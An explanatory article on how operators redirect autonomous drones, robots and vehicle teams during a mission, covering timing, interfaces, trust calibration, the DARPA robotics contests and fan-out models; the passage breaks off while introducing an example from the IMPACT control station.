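# Redirecting autonomous systems during a mission: interfaces, trust and control when communications fail

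## What it takes to redirect a machine already at work

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person steering each move, such as a survey drone, planetary rover, driverless taxi or AI software agent. Its operator is the person responsible for it during the task, whether or not they steer it directly. Redirecting the system means stopping it or changing its goal, route, method or limits while it is at work. Redirectability is whether the operator can do this in time to matter. Most research papers use a broader term, directability, which also covers assigning tasks before the work begins and the hints and warnings teammates use to influence each other.

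In a hypothetical case, a survey drone is photographing a flooded valley in parallel lines, with its operator in a van a few kilometres away. A rescue helicopter is coming to lift people off a roof inside the survey area, so the drone must leave its route. Aviation authorities are preparing for real conflicts of this kind. DRONELIFE (2026) reported that NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and several companies had tested priority-airspace features in the software services that coordinate drone traffic, for cases where an emergency mission and a commercial flight need the same airspace.

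### The steps of a redirection

Getting the drone clear takes seven steps:

1. The operator notices that something has changed.
2. The operator decides what the drone should do instead.
3. The operator expresses that decision as an order the equipment can carry.
4. The command link, the channel that carries orders to the machine and reports back from it, delivers the order.
5. The drone's software accepts the order.
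6. The software works out a new route.
7. The operator confirms that the drone has changed course.

Any one of the seven can fail while the other six work. An operator who is checking photographs for blur may never look at the traffic display. Automation can make problems even harder to notice by compensating for them. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes aircraft automation that corrects for ice on a wing without alerting the crew. The pilots find out only when the automation is close to the limit of what it can correct, so they may take over late or unprepared.

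Deciding is hard for someone who was thinking about something else a moment ago. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, says a major problem throughout the history of automation has been that a person busy with one task must suddenly take control of another, and cannot switch quickly enough to diagnose what has gone wrong. The interface can also make it harder to carry out a decision. Suppose the operator decides within seconds to keep the drone south of the river until the helicopter has gone. If the ground software only has a box for the next waypoint, the operator has to translate that decision into a series of coordinates under pressure, and may get one wrong.

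Radio links lose messages, so MAVLink's *Command Protocol*, a set of messaging rules for drones, requires the sender to retransmit a command automatically if no acknowledgement comes back. This works well when losses are random. If the link drops one message in five, three transmissions in a row all fail only about once in 125 tries (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). Each retry takes time, though, and the calculation doesn't hold under jamming, which blocks many messages in a row.

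A drone may receive an order and still not carry it out. PX4, an autopilot program for drones, can respond to a command in seven ways: accepted, temporarily rejected, denied, unsupported, failed, in progress and cancelled. MAVLink allows only one copy of a given long-running command at a time, so a second copy with new coordinates is "temporarily rejected" unless the operator cancels the first. An accepted order can also fail later, for example when the only route out of the valley is longer than the battery allows.

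People notice how much they need confirmation when it is missing. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one staff member had seen it and telephoned to ask. An operator whose screen shows where a drone was some seconds ago faces the same problem but has no one to call.

Redirecting the machine succeeds only if all seven steps work. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all seven work about 70% of the time (0.95 to the seventh power). Improving the radio alone would barely raise that figure.

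### The time condition

Every action has a point of no return, the moment after which an order can no longer prevent or undo it. A redirection succeeds only if its steps together take less time than remains before that moment:

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(express) + t(deliver) + t(accept) + t(replan) + t(confirm) < time remaining

Suppose the drone flies at 40 metres per second and the edge of the airspace reserved for the helicopter is 2 kilometres ahead. The drone will reach the edge in 2,000 ÷ 40 = 50 seconds, but the operator has less time than that because the drone needs room to turn. At seven degrees per second, its turning circle has a radius of about 330 metres, so it must begin turning roughly 8 seconds before the edge, which leaves the operator about 42 seconds. If the reserved airspace moves with the helicopter and approaches the drone at 60 metres per second, the gap closes at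 100 metres per second and the drone reaches the edge in 20 seconds, before allowing for the turn.

Here is how two operators might spend those 42 seconds. The figures are made up, to show how the sum behaves.

| Step | Operator watching traffic | Operator checking photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 s | 20 s |
| Decide | 8 s | 12 s |
| Express | 6 s | 8 s |
| Deliver | 1 s | 4 s (one retry) |
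| Accept | 1 s | 1 s |
| Replan | 2 s | 2 s |
| Confirm | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 28 s | 52 s |

The operator checking photographs runs out of time despite making no mistakes after looking up. The attentive operator succeeds with 14 seconds to spare. But if the confirmation step shows that the order did not take effect, a second attempt from "express" onwards takes another 15 seconds, so even this operator has only one try. The total includes confirmation time because learning that an order failed is useful only while there is time to send another. The easiest remedy may be to fly slower. At 20 metres per second, the same drone has 92 seconds instead of 42.

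Measurements suggest that the human steps take up much of the time needed to redirect an aircraft. Vu, Morales and colleagues, in *Influence of UAS Pilot Communication and Execution Delay on Controller's Acceptability Ratings*, split the response to an air traffic controller's order into four delays: the wait before the pilot replies, the wait before the pilot starts the manoeuvre, the aircraft's own lag, and the time until the change shows on the controller's screen. They put eight experienced controllers in charge of simulated traffic that included one drone, and added waits of 1.5 or 5 seconds. On average, the drone's pilot began to carry out an order 6 to 11 seconds after the controller had finished giving it. Subtracting the added wait leaves about five seconds, in a simulator where the pilot was expecting orders every few minutes. The controllers found the pilot's spoken replies acceptable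 92% of the time when the added delay was short and 64% when it was long. The delay in execution had less influence on their ratings.

Laboratory studies probably overstate how well pilots perform. In *UAS Integration in the NAS Flight Test 6*, Vincent, Rorie and colleagues (2021) had pilots steer a real drone away from a real crewed aircraft. All the pilots kept a safe distance, but they reacted more slowly and made larger manoeuvres than pilots in the earlier simulations. Sensor range also limited response time in those simulations. When the drone's sensors did not detect other aircraft until they were 1.5 or 2 nautical miles away, the first level of alert rarely appeared, and operators never had enough time to respond to it before it became an urgent warning.

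The acceptable delay depends on the setting. In *Impact of Latency and Reliability on Separation Assurance with Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, Bulusu, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 flights converging on an airport, with up to half of them flown remotely. With responses of up to 30 seconds and fewer than 20% of messages lost, no two aircraft came too close. With two-minute responses and 50% of messages lost, between 15 and 22 pairs did. Pilots may not always respond within 30 seconds, since an earlier drone simulator study cited by Bulusu and colleagues measured responses as long as a minute.

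Their simulation had no automatic collision avoidance on board, which makes it a harsher test than a real airport. But it shows an effect that the simple sum leaves out: a missed order makes the controller's problem harder, because the aircraft are now closer and fewer manoeuvres will separate them. Average delays on arrival fell as communication got worse, partly because aircraft that never received their orders flew straight on, so punctuality was a misleading measure of how well the system was working.

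### Supervisory control and the kinds of order

The drone's operator is exercising supervisory control, setting goals and watching while the machine does the moment-to-moment steering. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. HFES, a professional society for human factors specialists, divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. Because intervention follows monitoring and diagnosis, an operator who has stopped monitoring or cannot diagnose the problem will intervene badly, however good the controls are.

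"Intervening" covers orders that make very different demands.

| Order | In the drone example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | End the survey and land at the nearest safe field | One short message, and an earlier decision by the designers about what "stop" means in the air |
| Pause | Circle here until told otherwise | A short message now, another to resume, and enough battery to wait |
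| New goal | Photograph the eastern bank instead | A description of the new task, and software able to plan it |
| New limits | Carry on, but stay south of the river | A way to express a boundary, and software that respects it while replanning |
| New method | Carry on, but fly the lines in reverse order | Some access to how the machine does its work |
| Manual takeover | The operator steers the drone out by hand | A fast, steady link and the operator's full attention |

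A stop order is the easiest to send but often the hardest to define. A wheeled robot can brake and stand still, but a fixed-wing drone would fall if it stopped in the air. Its designers must therefore choose a substitute, such as circling or landing, and the operator must know which one they chose. Manual takeover has an obvious meaning, but it needs the communications link continuously and depends on it more than any other order does. It also forces the operator into the sudden switch that the Defense Science Board warned about.

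New limits and new methods get less attention than the stop button, but they may be the best choice in the helicopter case because most of the survey can continue. In early software research on them, Myers and Morley (2001), in *Human Directability of Agents*, built a framework in which a supervisor writes policies that take effect while software agents are running. Some policies set how much the agents may decide without asking, and others recommend how to do a task. Klein and colleagues also saw policies as attractive because people can change the bounds on a machine's behaviour without rewriting its code, and can tighten them at once when it performs poorly.

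The effects of a policy are harder to predict than those of a stop order. The operator has to foresee how the machine will behave within the new bounds, and an instruction such as "stay south of the river" may produce a route that no one expected.

### What designers should provide

Defence policy took up this kind of control largely as a question of trust. The Defense Science Board studied why the US military was slow to adopt autonomous systems, and listed low observability, predictability, directability and auditability among the barriers to trusting them. When something goes wrong, "as it will sooner or later", the board wrote, people or other machines on the team must be able to "intervene, correct, or terminate actions" promptly and appropriately. Auditability means keeping a record of the reasoning behind a machine's actions that people can understand and no one can alter. Unlike the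 other three, it helps investigators afterwards but not anyone trying to redirect the machine during a mission.

The finding is the judgement of a board that heard briefings from defence programmes, companies and researchers. The board ran no experiment and did not rank the barriers. Its list also includes machines that sense and reason differently from people, machines that do not monitor their own condition, poor interfaces, systems that change as they learn, and weak mutual understanding of goals. As an example of the last barrier, the board cites airliner accidents of the 1990s in which the crew might be trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was carrying out a climb away from the runway. Those crews had controls but misunderstood what the automation was set to do, and a person with that kind of misunderstanding can redirect a machine into danger.

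The board took its vocabulary from research on teamwork. Klein and colleagues began with what people need to work together: an agreement to do so, actions that the others can predict, a willingness to take direction as conditions change, and enough shared knowledge to understand each other's signals. They turned these needs into ten challenges for builders of automation, the fourth of which is that agents must be directable. They warned that complexity which people cannot see into, combined with poor directability, can be "a formula for disaster". They also noted that the more a machine adapts on its own, the less predictable it becomes. An adaptive drone that finds its own way round bad weather may therefore be harder to redirect than a simple one that follows preset lines.

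Ten years later Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned the idea into a method for engineers, which they tried out in a robot contest. It rests on definitions that much of the later literature shares:

- **Observability** means making the relevant parts of one's own status, and of what one knows about the team, the task and the surroundings, visible to others. For an operator it comes down to seeing what the machine is doing and what state it is in.
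- **Predictability** means acting regularly enough that others can count on it when they plan their own actions. The operator can tell what the machine will do next.
- **Directability** means being able to direct the behaviour of others and to take direction from them. It includes firm commands, and also suggestions and warnings.

The definitions apply to both the operator and the machine. A drone that alerts its operator to a helicopter is directing the operator's attention, and without that alert the seven steps may never start. Johnson and colleagues use an earlier field study of a science team working with a robot in the desert to show what happens when the properties are missing. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they had trouble working out what had gone wrong. They also puzzled over why it had made certain decisions. The robot alone controlled some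 actions, and the team could not overrule it.

Johnson and colleagues argue that a designer should provide enough of each of the three properties to support the ways in which people and machine actually depend on one another, rather than maximise all three. They add that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Excess can make the time condition harder to meet, because extra readings on the screen can lengthen the noticing step and extra menu options can lengthen the ordering step. The weakness of this advice is that it gives no number for "enough". A team has to work that out for each task, and may learn that it guessed too low only when an order arrives late.

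*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) collects general requirements from the research literature that engineers can write into a contract. It was published by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. Its section on directability calls for ways to redirect a machine's resources and tasks, to stop it, to override it and take partial or full manual control, and to switch between levels of automation. The machine must not remove the person from command or prevent the operator from exceeding normal operating limits when the operator judges that necessary.

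Redirection depends just as much on requirements elsewhere in the guide. Alerts must come early enough, and with enough information, for the operator to intervene effectively. The machine must also keep itself safe if the operator is absent. A drone that meets every directability requirement but can't do this is safe only while someone is in the van and the link holds.

McDermott and colleagues tell designers to keep automation always subordinate to the operator, and also to consider giving it final authority over some time-critical decisions. These instructions are in tension, but both make sense given how little time some decisions allow. If the drone is 200 metres from another aircraft, no person can complete the seven steps in time, so a decision reserved for a person would not get made. Designers can still leave the operator in charge of the rule by letting them set beforehand when the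 drone may swerve by itself and how far. The guide gives no threshold for "time-critical", but designers could set one by comparing the expected length of the seven steps with the time remaining.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People use "trust" to mean several different things, and they often switch between meanings when arguing about control of machines. Strictly, trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the machine when something is at stake. Reliance is acting on that willingness, such as by leaving the drone alone to fly its lines. Trustworthiness is how far the machine deserves that reliance.

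Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they treat reliance as behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Operators may trust an automatic function and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on. They may also use a machine they do not trust. The Defense Science Board expected that, without trust, the military would still use autonomous systems for missions it could perform in no other way. So a count of how often operators use or override a machine does not measure how much they trust it.

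Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's trustworthiness. Lee and See call the mismatches overtrust, where trust exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust, where it falls short. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The crew had time to redirect the ship, but overtrust kept them from noticing the problem, and better controls would not have made up for that. At the other extreme, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. An operator who distrusts a reliable drone will keep interrupting it, and each unnecessary order is another chance for something to go wrong.

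Trust can also be calibrated too coarsely, so that a large drop in what the machine can do produces only a small drop in trust. Lee and See call this poor resolution. A drone may be excellent at following lines over open fields but poor at replanning near power cables, and an operator with a single overall opinion of it will be wrong about one or the other. This is why McDermott and colleagues ask designers to aim for appropriate trust "rather than greater trust", and to have the machine show which situations need closer watching.

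It is unclear whether being able to redirect a machine makes operators trust it more, though the Defense Science Board implies that it does by treating poor directability as a barrier to trust. The most widely used definition that Lee and See found, from the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control that party. By that definition, a good recall button reduces the need for trust because it makes the operator less vulnerable. An operator may send a drone out more readily because they can call it back, without trusting it any more than before. Distinguishing this greater reliance from greater trust would require an experiment that measures the two separately as operators gain or lose control.

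## Directing a humanoid robot over a restricted link: the DARPA robotics contests

Between 2013 and 2015 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran three contests for robots that might one day work in places too dangerous for people, such as the Fukushima nuclear plant after its 2011 accident. Operators had to direct a robot they could not see, over a link that DARPA had deliberately degraded.

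The first contest, the Virtual Robotics Challenge of June 2013, took place in simulation. Twenty-six teams qualified. They came from Brazil, China, Germany, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *Gazebo in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge* (2016), a set of slides about the simulator. Each team controlled a simulated Atlas, a humanoid with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. Atlas had three tasks: to walk across mud, hills and debris; to drive a small vehicle along a road and get out; and to attach a hose to a spigot and open a valve. Teams had five half-hour runs at each task and could score up to four points per run. DARPA moved the objects and obstacles between runs.

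DARPA's *Members of Top Nine Software Teams Move Forward* (2013) describes a link on which a message and its reply took half a second and each run had a fixed data allowance of 60 to 900 megabits. Spread over 30 minutes, the smallest allowance comes to about 33 kilobits per second (60,000,000 ÷ 1,800). The winning team's video, at one small frame per second and the lowest quality, used 10 kilobits per second. Its laser data, which gave the operator a rough map, used another 10 to 20, so the smallest allowance left room for little else.

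Even less bandwidth was available for orders to the robot. The winning team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). Its paper, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), gives the lowest data rate as 64 bits per second. That figure must refer to orders, since even the poorest video needed 150 times as much. The team compressed the target position of a hand or foot to about 64 bits, so it could send roughly one order a second. Each order described the target relative to a numbered, stored position of the robot's pelvis, so it still referred to the same place if the robot moved before the order arrived.

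DARPA's draft *Virtual Robotics Challenge Technical Guide* (2012) also included plans for dropouts of up to five seconds, during which all data would be lost, but the announcement after the contest mentions only the delay and the data allowance.

### Deciding who should help whom

DARPA meant the data limits to push teams towards more autonomous robots. IHMC instead designed for a robot and an operator who would help each other, and accepted the penalty for using more data. Johnson and colleagues, who were part of the team, used a chart called an interdependence analysis table to work out where help would matter.

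Part of the idea came from collaborative control, which the roboticist Fong developed in a 2001 thesis on driving vehicles remotely. Fong's robot could steer round obstacles but could not always tell whether it could safely drive over one. When unsure, it sent a picture to the operator's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question, such as "Can I drive through?" If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself, so a slow link did not have to stop it. Johnson and colleagues extended the idea so that the robot could also help the operator, and either could help with any part of the work, including sensing, planning and movement.

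Designers build the table in five steps:

1. Break the task into parts small enough to judge separately. Picking up the hose includes walking to it, positioning a hand, grasping and checking the grasp.
2. List the abilities each part needs, such as sensing, interpretation, decision or action.
3. List the ways the team could share the part. Atlas might do it with the operator's support, or the operator might do it with support from Atlas.
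4. Rate each performer and each supporter by colour.
5. For each arrangement worth supporting, derive what each party must be able to see, predict and direct.

The colours mean different things for performers and supporters:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
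| Orange | Has some of the ability, but not enough | Must help, or the work cannot be done |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Some rows led directly to a design decision. With half a second of delay, an operator can do almost nothing to help a robot keep its balance, so Atlas had to execute its footsteps alone. The team worked hard to make its walking software reliable. Recognising the hose was easy for the operator, so the team never wrote software to do it.

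Positioning the hand for the grasp was less clear-cut, because neither party was fully reliable and each could help the other. Worked through, the row looks like this:

| Arrangement | Ratings | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas positions the hand, operator supports | Both yellow | The operator can see where Atlas's model places the hose, correct it, and see where the arm will go |
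| Operator positions the hand, Atlas supports | Both yellow | The operator can view hand and hose from any side, move the hand as a whole, and learn before sending an order whether the arm can reach |

IHMC supported both arrangements, which took more work but left a second method available when the first failed. The ratings are the designers' own judgements, and "yellow" covers anything from an occasional slip to frequent failure. They also go out of date as the interface changes. The operator could not see the hose at all until the team built a video display, and that rating then had to change. Others have found the method usable. *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design* (Zach, 2016) used the tables to write requirements for a Marine Corps team of people, drones and ground robots. It produced a specification but did not test whether the resulting team worked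 better.

### Seeing a motion before it happens

IHMC's operator worked with two views of the same three-dimensional model, updated with the robot's sensor data. One showed the scene from the robot's viewpoint, with live video. The other let the operator look from any angle, which was essential for checking a grasp because the robot's hand hid the hose from its camera. Operators changed the angle of this second view an average of 34 times per hose run and used it for 87% of the commands they gave through the two views.

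To make Atlas walk, the operator dragged a ring to the destination, and the software drew a line of proposed footsteps on the terrain. It coloured each footstep by risk, based on the slope of the foot and the distance from the previous step. Before Atlas started walking, the operator could move a single footstep, shift the destination until the risky steps landed somewhere better, or choose another path.

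Grasping worked in a similar way. The operator placed a virtual hose over the real one in the sensor data. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the operator could see the virtual hose slide away from the real one and drag it back. The operator then dragged a virtual arm to the intended position, and it turned green if the real arm could get there and red if it could not. These virtual arms accounted for 99% of arm commands in the five hose runs. The other 1% set joints individually, yet Johnson and colleagues report that three of the five runs would have failed without that option.

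The team learned most about passing control back and forth from its scripts, which were recorded sequences of commands. It first tried to automate the grasp by playing back a recording. This failed repeatedly, because Atlas could not check its own grasp and the operator had no chance to do so. The team then showed each command on the screen before Atlas carried it out, but an operator who spotted a problem still had to abandon the script and record another. The final version let the operator change, repeat or skip the next command.

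The operators used this freedom often. They ran 50 scripts over the five hose runs and let only half of them play without intervening. On average they paused nine times per run to check progress and made seven corrections. Eight scripts failed, and the operators recovered each time by retrying, adjusting or using another method. They could also change how closely they directed the robot without switching modes, letting it walk across flat ground on its own and placing individual steps on rubble.

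### What the scores can show

IHMC won with 52 of 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39 and MIT third with 34, and the ninth-placed team scored 23. IHMC took all 20 points for walking, 19 for the hose and 13 for driving. Its first two driving runs earned one point each. IHMC had written automatic driving software but ran out of time to integrate it, so the operators steered with the arrow keys.

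Johnson and colleagues attribute the result to resilience rather than flawless performance, and the fall counts partly support this. IHMC's and Worcester's robots each fell 12 times, but IHMC finished 13 points ahead, so staying upright can't explain the gap between those two teams. The interface may not explain it either, since the teams also differed in their walking software, preparation and skill at manipulation.

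The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) prepared unusually thoroughly. Anyone on the team could try out as an operator, but they had to show that they could reliably score full marks and had to requalify whenever the software changed. The team built practice courses harder than DARPA's examples and gave each operator only one kind of task. It also had years of experience with walking robots. In its own account, IHMC credits hours of practice as well as the scripts for its success with the hose. The ranking doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed, and nobody reran the contest without the previews to test their effect.

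The records of what operators did are better evidence for the design, because operators needed controls that simple playback would not have offered to recover from eight failed scripts. But the designers were assessing their own system, in a simulator where the robot's model of itself was accurate. When the team moved to a real Atlas for the second contest in December 2013, errors in the measured joint angles made the arm on the screen differ slightly in position from the real one. The team had to calibrate the arms before operators could rely on the display for precise work.

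### The 2015 finals

DARPA held the finals in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. Each team had an hour for its robot to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, perform a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. The operators sat about a quarter of a mile away.

*Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, by IWL, the company that supplied the equipment for disrupting the link, describes two channels. A narrow one stayed open in both directions throughout, at 9,600 bits per second. A wide one carried video and three-dimensional scans from the robot at up to 300 megabits per second. The wide channel ran continuously during the outdoor tasks, but once the robot was indoors it opened for only one second at a time, between blackouts of up to 30 seconds. The blackouts became shorter as the run went on and ended after 45 minutes.

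The wide channel could carry as much data in one second as the narrow one could in nearly nine hours (300,000,000 ÷ 9,600 = 31,250 seconds). Operators could send an order at any time, but the detailed picture they were looking at might be half a minute old. Of the seven steps in a redirection, delivery still worked, but noticing and confirming became much harder.

Teams found ways to use the brief periods when the wide channel was open. Some compressed a complete view of the scene so that it took a third of a second to send, then sent it three times a second so that at least one copy would get through. Others sent small test messages to detect when the wide channel had opened, then used the narrow one to ask the robot for data, which worked only if they had kept the narrow channel clear. IWL notes that teams tailored their software to the pattern of this event, although they did not know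 the timing of the blackouts in advance. In a real disaster or under jamming, operators could not count on a clear second every half minute.

Operators also used the gaps to plan. Boston Engineering (2022), whose team DARPA chose to study the operators, describes how operators posed a model of the robot inside the last scan received, checked the planned movement from several angles, and then sent it. Preparing an order this way takes little data, so they could keep working through a blackout. The scene could change after the scan, but that risk mattered less in a contest where few things moved except the robot.

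The Robot Report found that only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. IHMC was one of them and came second, despite two falls on the first day. Its robot first fell while stepping down from a high cinder block, because its ankle reached the limit of its movement. The team knew that leaning the robot forward and raising its body would prevent this, but the operators did not realise that this step called for it. The robot fell again on the stairs, when the operators were hurrying and the software had a bug. On the second day they went slowly and finished in just over 50 minutes.

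### Operator errors and what helped

The cinder-block fall happened partly because the IHMC team missed a setting, despite practising several times a day and using a checklist built from past mistakes. A co-pilot read from the checklist while one person operated the robot, and two others planned strategy.

*NimbRo Rescue* (2018), an account by the team behind the robot Momaro, notes that operator mistakes caused failures for many teams. In Momaro's second run, an operator triggered the wrong motion. The team's interface had no safeguards against dangerous commands, and they thought a better interface could have prevented the mistake. The robot also became tangled in debris, a situation the operators had never practised, and its motors overheated while they tried to free it. Among other remedies, the team proposes that the robot pause by itself when something unexpected happens.

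Software and hardware, as well as people, caused failures. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that the joint team from Worcester and Carnegie Mellon University was the only one to attempt every task without a fall or a physical rescue. The team scored 14 of 16 points over two days and lost the other two because of a program design error and a broken arm.

Boston Engineering's researchers compared teams' interfaces with their results. Simulating a movement before executing it was the only technique they tested that made a statistically significant difference. Highly trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. This fits IHMC's experience in 2013. However, each team chose its own methods, so the difference may have arisen because better-organised teams were more likely to build a simulator. Among teams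 with strong technique overall, those that simulated first also had more incidents, perhaps because they attempted more.

The failure to find an effect for other techniques is only weak evidence that they don't help. Nineteen of the 20 teams studied combined several kinds of sensor data in one view, which left only one team for comparison. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, concluded that combining sensor data in several adjustable views did help, together with a good balance of work between operator and robot.

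Observers disagreed about whether the more successful robots were more autonomous. IWL's staff thought so, because these robots tended to send and receive the least data. Boston Engineering found little correlation between autonomy and performance, and reported that top teams used markedly different amounts of autonomy. Its conclusion is better supported, because its researchers watched the operators at work, while IWL judged from network traffic. A team can use little data and still direct its robot closely, by planning a movement in an old scan and sending one short order.

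Operator error remained a problem in DARPA's next robot contest, the Subterranean Challenge, which allowed only one person to direct a group of robots underground. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) attributes a significant share of the winning team's early mistakes to its operator, who was under pressure, had practised too little in unfamiliar places and was controlling several robots from several computers. The team redesigned its interface before the final.

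### From single orders to editable behaviours

Duncan Calvert, IHMC's co-pilot in 2015, then spent a decade developing the laboratory's control software. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, Calvert (2026) traces that work back to the remote control, scripts, and operator-placed virtual objects used in 2014 and 2015. By 2026 the laboratory's electric humanoid, Alex, could open and walk through doors and sort coloured balls with little attention from an operator.

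The newer software resembles the editable scripts of 2013. An operator assembles a task from steps, can preview them, and can change or reorder them while the system is running. A marker shows which action comes next. The main addition is that steps can now include conditions, which let the robot detect that something is out of place and return to an earlier step without waiting for an order. In 2013 the operator had to make those checks and retries, with a delay of half a second.

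A robot that needs fewer commands should lose less time when the link is poor. Calvert's experiments measured how fast the robot worked and how quickly and easily people could create and adapt its behaviours, but were not designed to test performance over a degraded link. Repeating the door tests with the communication blackouts of the 2015 contest would show how much of the improvement remains under those conditions.

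## One operator redirecting many vehicles: preset plays and swarm tactics

At the 2015 robot finals, IHMC used an operator, a co-pilot and two planners to direct one humanoid. By contrast, the US Defense Department's drone roadmap for 2005 to 2030 called for systems that let one operator control several aircraft.

An operator who steers each vehicle separately soon runs out of time. Suppose the operator in the flooded valley has five drones when the helicopter approaches and must redirect them all within the same 42 seconds. An attentive operator takes 13 seconds to notice and decide for all five. Each drone then needs another 15 seconds for the order, the reply, the new route and the check that it has turned. The first drone is clear after 28 seconds. The second takes until 43 seconds, one second too late, and the fifth until 88. Sending every order before checking any of them would still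 be too late for the last drone, because entering five orders at six seconds each takes until 43 seconds. A single order to the whole group could take 28 seconds however many drones were in it.

### How many vehicles one person can look after

Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can look after at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring its performance back up.

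fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 240 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 240 ÷ 60 + 1 = 5. The "+ 1" is the drone the operator is attending to while the other four fly alone.

The formula's terms affect one another, so adding vehicles is harder than the formula makes it look. An operator with more robots to remember takes longer over each one. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that designers can lengthen neglect time by slowing a robot down, which doesn't help if the job is to reach a destination quickly. Some tasks also can't use as many robots as the operator could manage. For example, a third robot adds nothing if there are only two targets to reach.

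A bigger omission is that vehicles have to wait. A drone may need help while the operator is busy with another, or the operator may not notice that it needs help at all. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, put this waiting time into the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Here is the effect on the example, with made-up times:

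| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 240 s | 60 s | 0 s | 5 |
| Faster controls, no waiting | 240 s | 30 s | 0 s | 9 |
| Waiting included | 240 s | 60 s | 60 s | 3 |
| Faster controls, waiting included | 240 s | 30 s | 60 s | 3.7 |

Halving the interaction time nearly doubles the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, if waiting time is ignored. When each drone also waits a minute for the operator's attention, the same improvement adds less than one drone.

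Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays by asking 12 people to supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a new plan and one with 13. Operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with a problem after selecting the aircraft. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator dealt with another one, and an average of 263.7 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Some operators forgot an aircraft and left it circling, and others let one fly into a dangerous area without trying to redirect it.

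Under the heavier workload, predicted fan-out was 36% to 67% lower when waiting time was included, depending on which of four decision aids the operator had. The reduction was 36% even with the most automated aid, which acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another aid highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to spread the work, but people using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each aid, so the percentages are rough. The large noticing delay is harder to dismiss, because it made up well over half of all waiting time under both workloads.

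*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the shortfall to operators' beliefs about their machines. It splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long the operator thinks it can. An operator who expects the drone to last only 120 seconds will return twice as often as necessary, and the original formula then gives a fan-out of 3 instead of 5. One who expects it to last longer than it can will return too late. In their study, the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more accurate. Operators with well-calibrated trust should therefore be able to look after more vehicles, even if the vehicles are no better.

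All these formulas use averages, but redirections often come in bursts. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, object that neglect and interaction times help only if the demands on an operator's attention are predictable, which is rare in combat. The helicopter causes the same problem. A fan-out of five means that an operator can keep five drones working if they need help at different times, but the operator may not be able to move all five at once.

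### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who studied how people work with automation, borrowed their solution from team sports, where a captain calls a play by name and the players already know their parts. An operator can likewise call a preset team action by name, then adjust or cancel it as a unit. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) designed the version in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* for unmanned combat aircraft, but thought the approach would suit land, sea or space vehicles equally well.

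Calling a play works only if the operator and the software divide the task in the same way. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman call this a shared hierarchical task model. "Watch the bridge", for example, might consist of choosing a drone, flying there, circling and pointing the camera. An operator can hand over the whole task or specify any part of it. They can also state a goal, supply some of the plan, forbid or require something, or set priorities, and leave the rest to the software.

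The US Air Force Research Laboratory built this kind of control into IMPACT, a prototype control station for guarding a simulated military base with aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. Suppose a message arrives about an unidentified boat near the shore. The operator redirects a patrolling drone in six steps:

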